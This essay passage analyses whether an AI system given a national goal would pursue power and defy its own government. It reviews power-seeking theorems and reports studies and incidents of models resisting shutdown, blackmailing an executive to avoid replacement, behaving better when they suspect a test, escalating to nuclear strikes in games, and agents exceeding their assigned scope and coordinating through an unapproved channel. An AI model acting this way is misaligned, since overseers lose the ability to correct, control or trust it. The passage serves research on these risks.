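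Promises could reduce the danger if each side could trust them. The ministers might promise to restart the system after a month's inspection. If that raised A's chance after a shutdown from 0.30 to 0.60, the system would lock them out only if it thought a shutdown was more than 50% likely, even with the original 0.70. But a government cannot easily bind its successors, and the ministers could not reliably check a promise from the system.

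The ministers could also shut the system down while it was too weak to lock them out. Rendall and his co-authors think that people could stop a system determined to thwart them only before it became superintelligent. A shutdown at that stage would sacrifice little and would probably succeed, but the ministers might have seen only obedience from the system.

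## Whether a system would pursue what is useful to it

The calculations about sabotage and stop orders assumed that state A's system would do whatever most improved A's chance of keeping its lead. Premise 4 states this assumption and adds that the system would take harmful actions to that end. Both claims need a defence, because people routinely pass up actions that would be useful to them.

### Useful, pursued and pursued too far

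Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

- power would help achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power;
- they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He uses money to illustrate the differences. More of it would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in a modest way, since he hopes to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

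Showing that more chips would be useful to state A's system requires knowing only its goal and what chips do. Showing that it would try to get them also requires knowing the downsides of trying and the system's other goals. Showing that it would take them from hospitals or hide them from the ministry requires knowing how much of everything else it would sacrifice.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar division and concentrates on the drawbacks of pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would find resources so easy to acquire that it would go after them. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small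 is already assuming something about the agent's desires. For state A's system, premise 1 supplies that assumption. If the system values only A's lead, then it has no reason to protect a citizen's privacy or a minister's trust, except where losing them would weaken A.

Premise 4 is weaker than Thorstad's claim about catastrophe. It requires only that the system go further than its government intended or can easily reverse, which it could do just by hiding a reserve of chips. An argument that AI systems would stop short of disempowering humanity therefore rules out only some of the ways the premise could be true.

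### What the theorems count

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove that an agent would pursue what is useful to it. They asked what an agent would do if it always made the best possible choice for its goal, whatever that goal was.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it can settle permanently in a workshop, a library or a garden. Its goal gives each of these four outcomes a different score. If each is equally likely to score highest, shutdown is the best outcome in one case out of four, and the agent does better to avoid it in the other three. With 99 places to settle, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

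Turner and his co-authors similarly define power as how well an agent could do on average across many goals. If each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 0.50 on average, while the best of the three other outcomes scores 0.75. The agent at the junction has more power because it can still choose whichever outcome scores best under its goal.

The example assumes a patient agent. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare being off with standing at the junction, and would choose each about half the time. The example also depends on shutdown ruling out everything else. In another environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the action that gives the agent more power is best only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. Similarly, taking over another agency's data centre might only delay work that State A's system could already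 do.

In these results, "most" refers to a count of goals. Turner and his co-authors take a goal, shuffle its scores among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled goals favour each action. They do not claim that every shuffled goal is equally likely in a real machine. They acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good goal, and that their results do not prove a superintelligent agent would seek power.

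Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the count to trained agents. They consider only goals that would have produced the behaviour the agent showed in training, and assume that it has learned one of these at random. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, they swap the score for shutdown with the score for another state that the agent could keep returning to. Neither state came up in training, so the altered goal fits the training record equally well, but the agent can now collect the high score repeatedly by carrying on. If there are n such states, each goal that makes shutdown the best choice has n counterparts that make carrying on the best choice, so the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1). With three states,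 that fraction is again three in four.

The proof requires that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it met in training. A war might come close to meeting this condition for A's system. But if the ministry had rehearsed stop orders in wartime, the scores for obeying them would no longer be free to vary, and the count would change.

Both results concern agents that make the best choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the idea to many agents that do not, including systems that learn by trial and error. The argument depends on whether changing a system's settings, such as its goal, can redirect its choices from one set of options to another. If many more settings lead it to choose from the larger set than from the smaller one, it will choose from the larger set under most settings, even if it is a mediocre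 planner.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) starts instead from one particular goal. It divides the world into regions and gives the agent a value for the state of each. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, can extract more resources there than it uses up, and can use the surplus to do better elsewhere. Every best plan then involves taking resources from that region.

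They extend the theorem to an agent that does care about the region. Suppose A's system values the best state of a neutral country's power grid at most 5 units more than the worst. If taking the electricity would let it gain 8 units elsewhere, every best plan takes some. If the gain were only 3, the theorem would not determine whether the system takes any. Concern for a region can therefore protect it only when the gain from exploiting it is small enough.

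An agent also interferes with the things it values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, some of which the agent can burn for the energy to switch others on. The agent burns almost every bit in a region it does not care about, and switches on or burns nearly every bit in a region it does care about. A's own territory would be like the second region, because the system would value A's strength. The system could still reorganise A's schools, factories and power supply in ways that few people living there wanted.

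### Objections to the counting

Counting goals may be a poor guide to the goal an agent actually gets. Thorstad illustrates this with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a man who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but it is implausible that Thorstad could easily have become that man. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, three-quarters of the ways of shuffling the values favour a crime, the same share as in the shutdown example, yet Thorstad is hardly more likely to commit one.

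This objection to using Turner and his co-authors' count as a forecast seems right. Krakovna and Kramar answer part of it by excluding goals that training has ruled out. But they still assume that the system's goal is drawn at random from those that remain, and a person's conduct is not random in every situation their upbringing failed to cover. Shuffling scores cannot show how learned values extend to new situations, because that depends on training.

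Training could also make power-seeking goals more likely than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. In its example, a system with broad misaligned goals expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well and earns high rewards, which strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. This depends on the system acquiring such goals and understanding its situation before training ends, which the counting theorems do not show either.

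Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the other button leads to three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to be harmless. Either designers have a remarkably easy safety measure, or the agent will notice that the dream states are all much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it means that counting outcomes is no longer enough to predict what the agent will do, because one also has to know which differences it cares about.

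He also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection matters less for state A, because a system resisting its own government's stop order is already one of the harms the argument predicts.

Gallow grants the random draw and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires come at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely than chance to choose a given act. If there are four acts on offer, anything above 25% counts as a bias, so a biased choice may still be improbable. He finds three biases:

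- towards choices that leave less up to chance;
- towards keeping its present desires;
- towards choices that allow more choices later.

He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such. In some decisions, pursuing these goals coincides with having more options, but more options also take longer to consider and can make others resentful, as tends to happen when a state acquires more weapons.

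*The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses convergence to support an argument about human override, points out that Gallow's analysis leaves some of the thesis intact. The paper relies on the biases towards keeping desires and keeping later choices open, and a system with both would have some reason to dislike a retraining order. But Gallow's conclusion is about the strength of the evidence, and a slight bias is weak support for expecting catastrophe.

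*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that such results are less informative in the many decisions where no sensible notion of power ranks the options. Political support, for example, might give A's system more power in one respect and new chips more in another, so a general tendency to seek power would not predict which it chose. The tendency predicts more if an agent has an opportunity to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A system on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage might have such an opportunity, but one that manages supply contracts for the navy would not.

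### When the goal is known

All the results that count goals apply when we do not know what an agent wants, but Premise 1 specifies what state A's system wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on superintelligence, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel sometimes. We know the destination of A's system, so we can work out directly whether it needs fuel.

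The earlier stop-order calculation did this by comparing A's chances of keeping its lead with and without the system. What three-quarters of randomly chosen goals would favour did not come into it. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the same line of research, makes clear that it describes a regularity across goals and does not tell readers when to seek power for their own. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the mathematical models that these theorems use.)

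Resources and continued operation would help a system secure lasting advantage, and anyone can check why without a theorem. They also help with this goal more than with many others. One of Gallow's examples is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because it would delay the milk. Lasting advantage has no delivery time, so a system that spent its first year building up capacity might lose very little.

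Knowing a system's goal does not show that it would pursue power, or pursue it to harmful lengths, unless nothing else guides it. The theorems add little here. Those that count goals do not cover how this goal competes with others in the same system. The theorem about regions does apply to a known goal, but its result depends on how much the system cares about what it would damage. In an earlier and longer paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad compares an AI that cared nothing for people to himself with coffee beans. He cares little for their welfare and grinds them every morning, and it should surprise nobody that such an AI would treat people badly. The hard question is what an agent would do if it did care. He accepts that it would sometimes move resources from one place to another, as any sensible government does, but he wants an argument that it would do so on a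 catastrophic scale.

If premise 1 is true in its strictest form, state A's system is in the same position as the man with the coffee beans, and it will pursue whatever serves the lead unless doing so does A more harm than good. A looser form of premise 1, in which national advantage is one final goal among several, is easier to believe but leaves premise 4 in doubt. A defender of the argument cannot use the looser form to make premise 1 plausible and then the strict form to establish premise 4.

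The counting theorems would be more relevant if premise 1 were false. A ministry that had trained a system on many tasks, and had no idea what goal it had learned, would be in roughly the position Krakovna and Kramar describe. Their result would give the ministry some reason to worry that the system would avoid shutdown in a wholly new situation, whether or not the system cared about A's rivalry with B.

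### What might hold the system back

Other values are the most obvious restraint. Suppose A's system could secretly divert chips from a hospital network and raise A's chance of keeping its lead from 0.70 to 0.74. If it considered the harm to patients as bad as losing 0.05 of that chance, it would leave the chips alone, but it would take them if doing so raised the chance to 0.90. Values that the system weighs against its main goal therefore restrain it least when it has the most to gain. Thorstad describes firmer scruples about robbing banks, which he says he may bend from time to time but would not cast aside even for great gain. A system with scruples of that kind would be much safer, but its developers would have to find out whether its scruples were that firm.

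A system that respected the law might be restrained in much the same way. It would not steal chips or plant malware in a neutral country's networks, but it could still outbid the hospital for next year's chips, lobby for an exemption from safety rules, and move its contracts to districts whose legislators opposed budget cuts. Many law-abiding people do similar things for money. Respect for law would therefore rule out the most alarming forms of acquisition but leave many of the gradual ones, which a system that feared retaliation from B was already more likely to choose.

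Respect for orders would do more to stop these legal methods, as long as someone noticed them and objected. It would also do more to make the system accept an order to shut down. But it could lead the system to break the law if a minister told it to. Developers would have to teach the system whether to follow the law or its orders when the two conflict.

A system might also fail to pursue useful things because it does not consistently pursue anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to treat an agent as a unitary optimiser, with one overriding goal that determines all the others. A language model selects its replies, with some randomness, from plausible continuations of the conversation, so it may not keep to a long plan. If secretly accumulating chips took twenty steps, and the model had a 90% chance of continuing with the plan at each step,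 it would complete the plan about 12% of the time.

This restraint also makes the system a less useful strategist. A ministry that wanted it to run a campaign against B over several years would pay engineers to make it more persistent. They might raise its chance of completing each step to 99%, and it would then complete all twenty steps 82% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli give another reason not to rely on this restraint, which is that power-seeking tendencies do not require an ideal maximiser. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* concludes that the strength of the convergence argument depends on both an agent's likely goals and how rational it is. Commercial and military demand would probably make a national system more rational, but no comparable pressure would automatically narrow its goals.

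### One answer about cancer

Many scenarios assume a system clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing it. Thorstad and others call this the problem of the wise fool. Thorstad offers the exchange in which GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of a cancer cure as evidence that even an ordinary language model need not be such a fool. He also asked the model about a simple game-playing agent that had learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It replied that hoarding keys made no sense when the points came from the chests.

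The cancer exchange does count against one version of the argument. The model brought in considerations that the instruction left out, which shows that a system need not pursue only the goal stated in its instruction. A minister who typed "secure lasting advantage over state B" into a similar system might get a plan that respected limits he had forgotten to mention.

The exchange cannot show much more than that. Thorstad described GPT-4o as far from the best model even then, and developers have since trained much more capable ones, often by different methods. A single answer doesn't show how often a model would answer differently. Thorstad's question also named the atrocity, so the model only had to recognise it as wrong. A system working through thousands of possible plans would have to notice the harm unprompted, and that harm might be a slightly higher risk of war over several years. The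 model also gave up nothing by refusing, so the exchange is a poor guide to what it would do if it had something to gain.

The distinction between understanding and motivation further limits the example. In the earlier paper, Thorstad distinguishes the two and says that critics cannot simply assume a superintelligence would lack either, which puts the burden of proof on anyone predicting catastrophe. A defence ministry deciding whether to deploy a system would reasonably put that burden on the developers, who would have to show that the system's moral understanding governed its plans.

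### Whether a contest would weaken the restraints

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that a system built for rivalry would lose some of the restraint of an ordinary assistant. A ministry does not want its system to refuse every request that would hurt someone. If training in simulated crises rewards A's victories, refusing a ruthless but effective move lowers the system's score, and training will make such refusals rarer. Instructions alone could have a similar effect. A system told that B is an enemy and that the country's survival is at stake might conclude that rules written for peacetime no longer apply.

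The theorem about regions suggests another way this could happen. In the example of the neutral country's power grid, the grid counted for at most 5 units in the system's objective. In quiet years, taking the electricity might gain the system 3 units, and the weight on the grid could be enough to protect it. If B were about to overtake A, the gain might rise to 8, and every best plan would then take some of the electricity, even though the grid still counted for as much as before. A ministry that had tested the system only in quiet years would have seen no sign of this.

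Krakovna and Kramar's result also offers some support, because a real war would probably differ from anything in training, and learned goals are least certain in unfamiliar situations. None of this is direct evidence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that predicts the results of its actions, and they acknowledge that their model handles competing agents only crudely. Krakovna and Kramar's proof applies to any sufficiently new situation, including a peaceful one. Neither paper examines how training a system to defeat an opponent affects its values.

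The reply also treats restraint towards B and restraint towards A as the same thing, although restraint towards A matters most for the argument about loss of control. Armies train soldiers to kill enemies, and most of those soldiers still obey their officers and the law. Rewarding a system for harming B could make it more willing to harm B without weakening its respect for A's orders, especially if the simulations penalised it for exceeding those orders.

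Researchers could test the reply by training two copies of a system, one on contests with a simulated rival and the other on equally difficult cooperative work. They could then give each copy the chance to take chips from one of A's hospitals, and order each to abandon a plan close to success. If the copy trained on contests treated only the rival more harshly, the reply would explain why such a system is dangerous to B but not why A's government would lose control of it. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, so the reply remains a plausible conjecture.

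## How current models behave in related tests and incidents

The most direct evidence on premise 4 is mostly role-play. It comes from studies in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries or gave them goals that the models' employers later abandoned, and from a few real incidents.

### Models in charge of countries

Much of the later work responds to an early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations. In the prompts, they gave each country a history and goals, some of which conflicted, and told the models that their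 actions would have real consequences.

All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Every model also built up armed forces, although disarming would have improved a country's political stability. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used them in about 7% of its actions.

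Those models are long out of date, and the result depended partly on the prompt. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of the game with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each condition ten times. When they asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They did not measure whether the countries still achieved their objectives, so a defence ministry could not tell how much the restraint had hindered them. But fewer than 50 extra words changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that it takes its aims from the prompt.

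Newer models can go much further in a crisis with higher stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

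No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level of a limited nuclear strike. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above that level are threats.

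The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale were more aggressive than it had announced. A government that judged such a system by its honesty in small matters could badly misjudge it. However, the models chose their announcements and actions separately, and the two could differ, so the game's design encouraged bluffing. The models were also bluffing an enemy, and had no government of their own to deceive.

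GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline than in open-ended games. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and its median peak escalation across the open-ended games was moving nuclear weapons forward. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its median peak in those lay between threatening the opponent's cities and giving a final warning before launch. Two of the games with a deadline ended with GPT-5.2 launching an all-out nuclear attack that it had not chosen. It had chosen the final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but a rule that simulates accidents turned both choices into an all-out attack. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

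The deadline may not have caused the change, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios that also differed in other ways. In one, intelligence reports warned that the opponent might launch within hours and that only decisive nuclear action could succeed. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The scenarios may also explain why no model made concessions, since all seven described losing or backing down as having severe consequences. With only 21 games, the win rates could easily differ in a repeat.

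Payne's games give some idea of how well models weigh the risk of retaliation, which was one of the main reasons for state A's system to hold back. The models did this rather badly. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, yet the models kept making them. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, and lost to a sudden nuclear threat. In another, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation but threatened the opponent's cities anyway in the same turn. Thorstad warned about this gap between understanding and motivation.

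### An order to win

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where the opponent, unlike the one in Payne's study, could not retaliate. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last of ten rounds. It is told that its leadership expects it to win, that launching wins immediately and that there will be no retaliation. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of three positions. Alpha was losing in the first, level in the second, and certain to win without launching in the third, where it held 55% of the disputed resource and its opponent held 10%.

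| Model, with English prompts | Launches when losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
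| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most relevant to a system pursuing lasting advantage, because a launch there could add only certainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this as its reason, saying that launching "eliminates all uncertainty". Bostrom's paperclip machine also kept working to gain certainty.

However, the game had no penalty for a launch, and its rules included nothing about civilians. A model that treated it as a puzzle would have had no reason to avoid launching. Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent mainly compared languages, so the results do not show how much the order to win contributed.

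The language of the prompt made a large difference to some models. When Touchent put the same question to Claude Sonnet in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 17% in the level game and from 40% to zero in the game it was already winning. Its answers also began to mention moral costs and millions of lives. Most of the models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too. Thorstad's scruple about robbing banks presumably doesn't depend on the language he thinks in, and a ministry would want its system's restraint to be at least as stable.

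Models look far more cautious when the question resembles ordinary policy advice. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, weapons programmes and arms control. They varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The eight included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which had launched in all 30 of Touchent's English games against an opponent they had already beaten.

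In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. This had only a modest effect, raising the combined rate of nuclear threats and use significantly for three of the eight models, and by 8.3 percentage points at most. The country the model was advising mattered more. The combined rate averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

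The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and DeepSeek gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of them. This much variation makes it hard to attribute a settled strategic aim to a model.

In multiple-choice arms control scenarios, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, which could be a problem for a state that wants its system to carry out a treaty. The fixed answers may partly explain this rate. When the researchers reran a few of the questions with the option to write an answer, the models wrote one in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The study has no human answers for comparison. A 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that older models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States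 and China.

None of these studies seems to have compared the same crisis with and without an order to win. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, comes closest. All eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score with few detectable lies, so a monitor that looked only for deception would have missed the escalation. But changing the framing changes much more than the goal, and a model given a story about coercion may simply continue it.

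In even the worst of these results, a model harms a rival on behalf of the side it was told to serve. At most, the results support the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents would actually pursue power as well as find it useful. Premise 4 requires a system to go further than its own government wants. These games don't show that, because the model usually plays the government or advises one that has asked it to win.

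### When the employer changes course

In 2025, Anthropic tested a situation closer to that of state A in a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In the first experiment, its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 handled all the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some versions, its instructions included the line "Your primary goal is to serve American interests", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, while the company was moving away from that aim.

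The researchers then gave a text version of the test to models from several developers, running each model 100 times. When the models faced both a conflict over goals and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often. The Decoder reported rates of 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario, models given a goal such as protecting American interests had the chance to pass company secrets to outsiders. In the most extreme scenario, some models left a manager to die.

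This resembles the treaty example, in which the system carries on after the ministers change their minds, but the controls make the national goal look less important. Many models still chose blackmail when the company's aims matched their own and the replacement was simply a better performer, and also when they were given no explicit goal. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. For many models, then, the threat of replacement was enough without the national goal. According to The Decoder, some models justified themselves by arguing that their own survival was in the company's interest, or that they did not trust the replacement. An agent reasoning from what would serve its goal could be expected to give such reasons, but so could a model writing a plausible story about such an agent.

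The model may have kept pursuing American interests because it was following instructions. The instruction to serve those interests was described as its primary goal, and nobody withdrew it. The model read in emails that the company's strategy had changed, but a system that only followed instructions might not have treated those emails as overriding its primary goal. Following instructions hardly explains the blackmail, though, which no instruction asked for. A fairer test of disobedience would have the person who wrote the instruction explicitly cancel it.

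Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had designed the experiments to leave the models few options. The study aimed to show that such cases exist, and a contrived scenario can do that, but it is a poor guide to how often they would occur in practice. The wording of the instructions can also change the results. When experimenters later ran the blackmail scenario on Ministral 8B, a small model, more permissive instructions raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%.

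According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to internet text in its models' training data, particularly fiction in which AI systems deceive people and fight to survive. A model given a prompt that resembles the opening of such a story might behave as the AI in the story would. If that is right, the models were not reasoning about what would serve their goals, and the experiment is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appears. It would still be evidence of danger, because a real system that resists being switched off is dangerous whatever the cause.

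A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic sorted runs of Claude Opus 4 by whether the model said its situation was real or a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. This comparison relies on the model's own remarks, and whatever led it to call a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely. Still, the difference is large enough that good behavior in an obvious test should not reassure anyone.

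In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that newer Claude models did much better on the original blackmail tests but failed in new ways in other simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting as a proxy. Training may have taught the models to avoid blackmail without making them generally reluctant to work around the people in charge. A ministry would also find failures of this kind harder to notice than blackmail, because a blackmailer has to make its demand known.

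### Orders to shut down

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was told to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and many prompts. In some conditions, a model interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

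These results resemble Omohundro's example of the chess robot. None of the models had been told to value its own survival, and staying on was useful only for finishing the work. But the instructions conflicted, because the models had been asked both to complete the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and stated that accepting shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting.

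This is good news for a ministry that can write clear instructions. It is more consistent with a system that is trying to follow instructions than with one that has a settled wish to keep running. It also shows that some models will override a shutdown to finish a trivial job if nobody has told them which instruction takes priority. State A's system might be in that position by accident, for instance if an official whose authority was in doubt ordered it to stop.

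In 2026 Mia Hopman and colleagues studied how often AI agents scheme, or covertly pursue goals their overseers would reject. They designed realistic tasks in which an agent could protect itself, gather resources or guard its goals from change, which are three of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. They found very little scheming, even when it would have benefited the agent, and awareness of being tested did not seem to explain the result. Prompts written to make an agent strongly goal-directed could raise the rate sharply, but the prompts developers use in real products rarely did.

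That result counts against premise 4 for ordinary agents. It is less reassuring about a system with a national mandate, because an order to secure lasting advantage over a rival is more like the prompts designed to cause trouble than like a coding assistant's instructions. Researchers could test where a ministry's mandate falls between the two by running the same tasks with a new prompt.

### Conduct outside the assigned scope

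In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

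Role-play is a weaker explanation here than in the blackmail scenarios, because Hugging Face is a real company and the agents did gain access. Their apparent motive fits instrumental convergence fairly well. Knowing how the scorer worked would help with almost any task in the evaluation, and the agents went outside their assignment to find out. They also gained a means of coordinating that nobody had given them.

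This evidence calls for caution because the evaluation had asked the agents to hack, so some may have misunderstood where the exercise ended. The agents were also sharing messages, so the 700 participants did not decide independently. If a handful of agents proposed the attack and the rest followed, the incident is better evidence of how misconduct spreads than of how often it begins. The agents did not need a long-term aim. An interest in scoring well on a narrow task with a definite end was enough, which matters for the proposal to rely on bounded subtasks.

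The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had measured similar conduct in a fully simulated environment. The institute gave models tasks and recorded whether they attacked targets outside their assigned scope. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for Astra, so the 29.2% figure does not describe the public version.

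It also does not show that Astra was four or five times as willing to exceed its instructions. The rates count completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost the same. In that case the two models would have been equally disobedient, and Astra, the newer model, would only have been better at completing the attack. A government might find this just as worrying, because a tendency that did little damage in a weak system would become dangerous in a stronger one even if the system's aims stayed the same.

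Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers have a strong commercial incentive to release models they have already trained, so the decision is some evidence that the failures were neither trivial nor easy to fix. It does not show why the model overstepped. An agent can exceed its authority to gain more resources, because it is careless about boundaries, or because it believes its user would approve.

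### From these tests to state A

None of these systems had a real national mandate. Some acted for countries in games, and others broke into a real company while working on a test. Whether state A's system would behave similarly depends largely on why these systems behaved as they did.

If the models in the blackmail and nuclear scenarios were playing the parts they had been given, State A's system would be playing a part too. Its instructions would name an enemy, describe the danger and assign it a role in the struggle, much as Payne's prompts did. A model that escalates because its prompt resembles a Cold War thriller could do the same when the prompt comes from a defence ministry. The role-play explanation therefore weakens the case that these models reason from goals to useful means, but it does less to support the expectation that they will behave well. It also suggests writing the instructions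 in duller language and testing whether that helps. Elbaum and Panter's results are mildly encouraging.

If the cause was confusion about instructions, the ministry's best remedy would be to set clear priorities among them and test those priorities in advance. They would have to cover cases that the laboratory versions left out, such as a disagreement between a court and a president, or an order that may be forged.

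It is harder to deal with a system that knows it is being tested. To test its system's loyalty realistically, State A would have to stage a convincing crisis, and a capable system might recognise that the crisis was staged. Records of the system's ordinary work would be more informative, because anyone who checked them could see whether it had slightly misused its budget or permissions or distorted its reports.

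The low rates in some of these studies are also less reassuring for a system that does a lot of work. If an agent oversteps its authority in one task out of 1,000, and a ministry gives it 5,000 tasks a year, the chance of at least one lapse in the year is over 99%. But premise 4 does not describe occasional, unrelated lapses, which would leave the ministry with separate problems to fix. The argument about state A needs the lapses to add up, with each one leaving the system better placed for the next. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found in repeated answers makes that doubtful for the models they tested.

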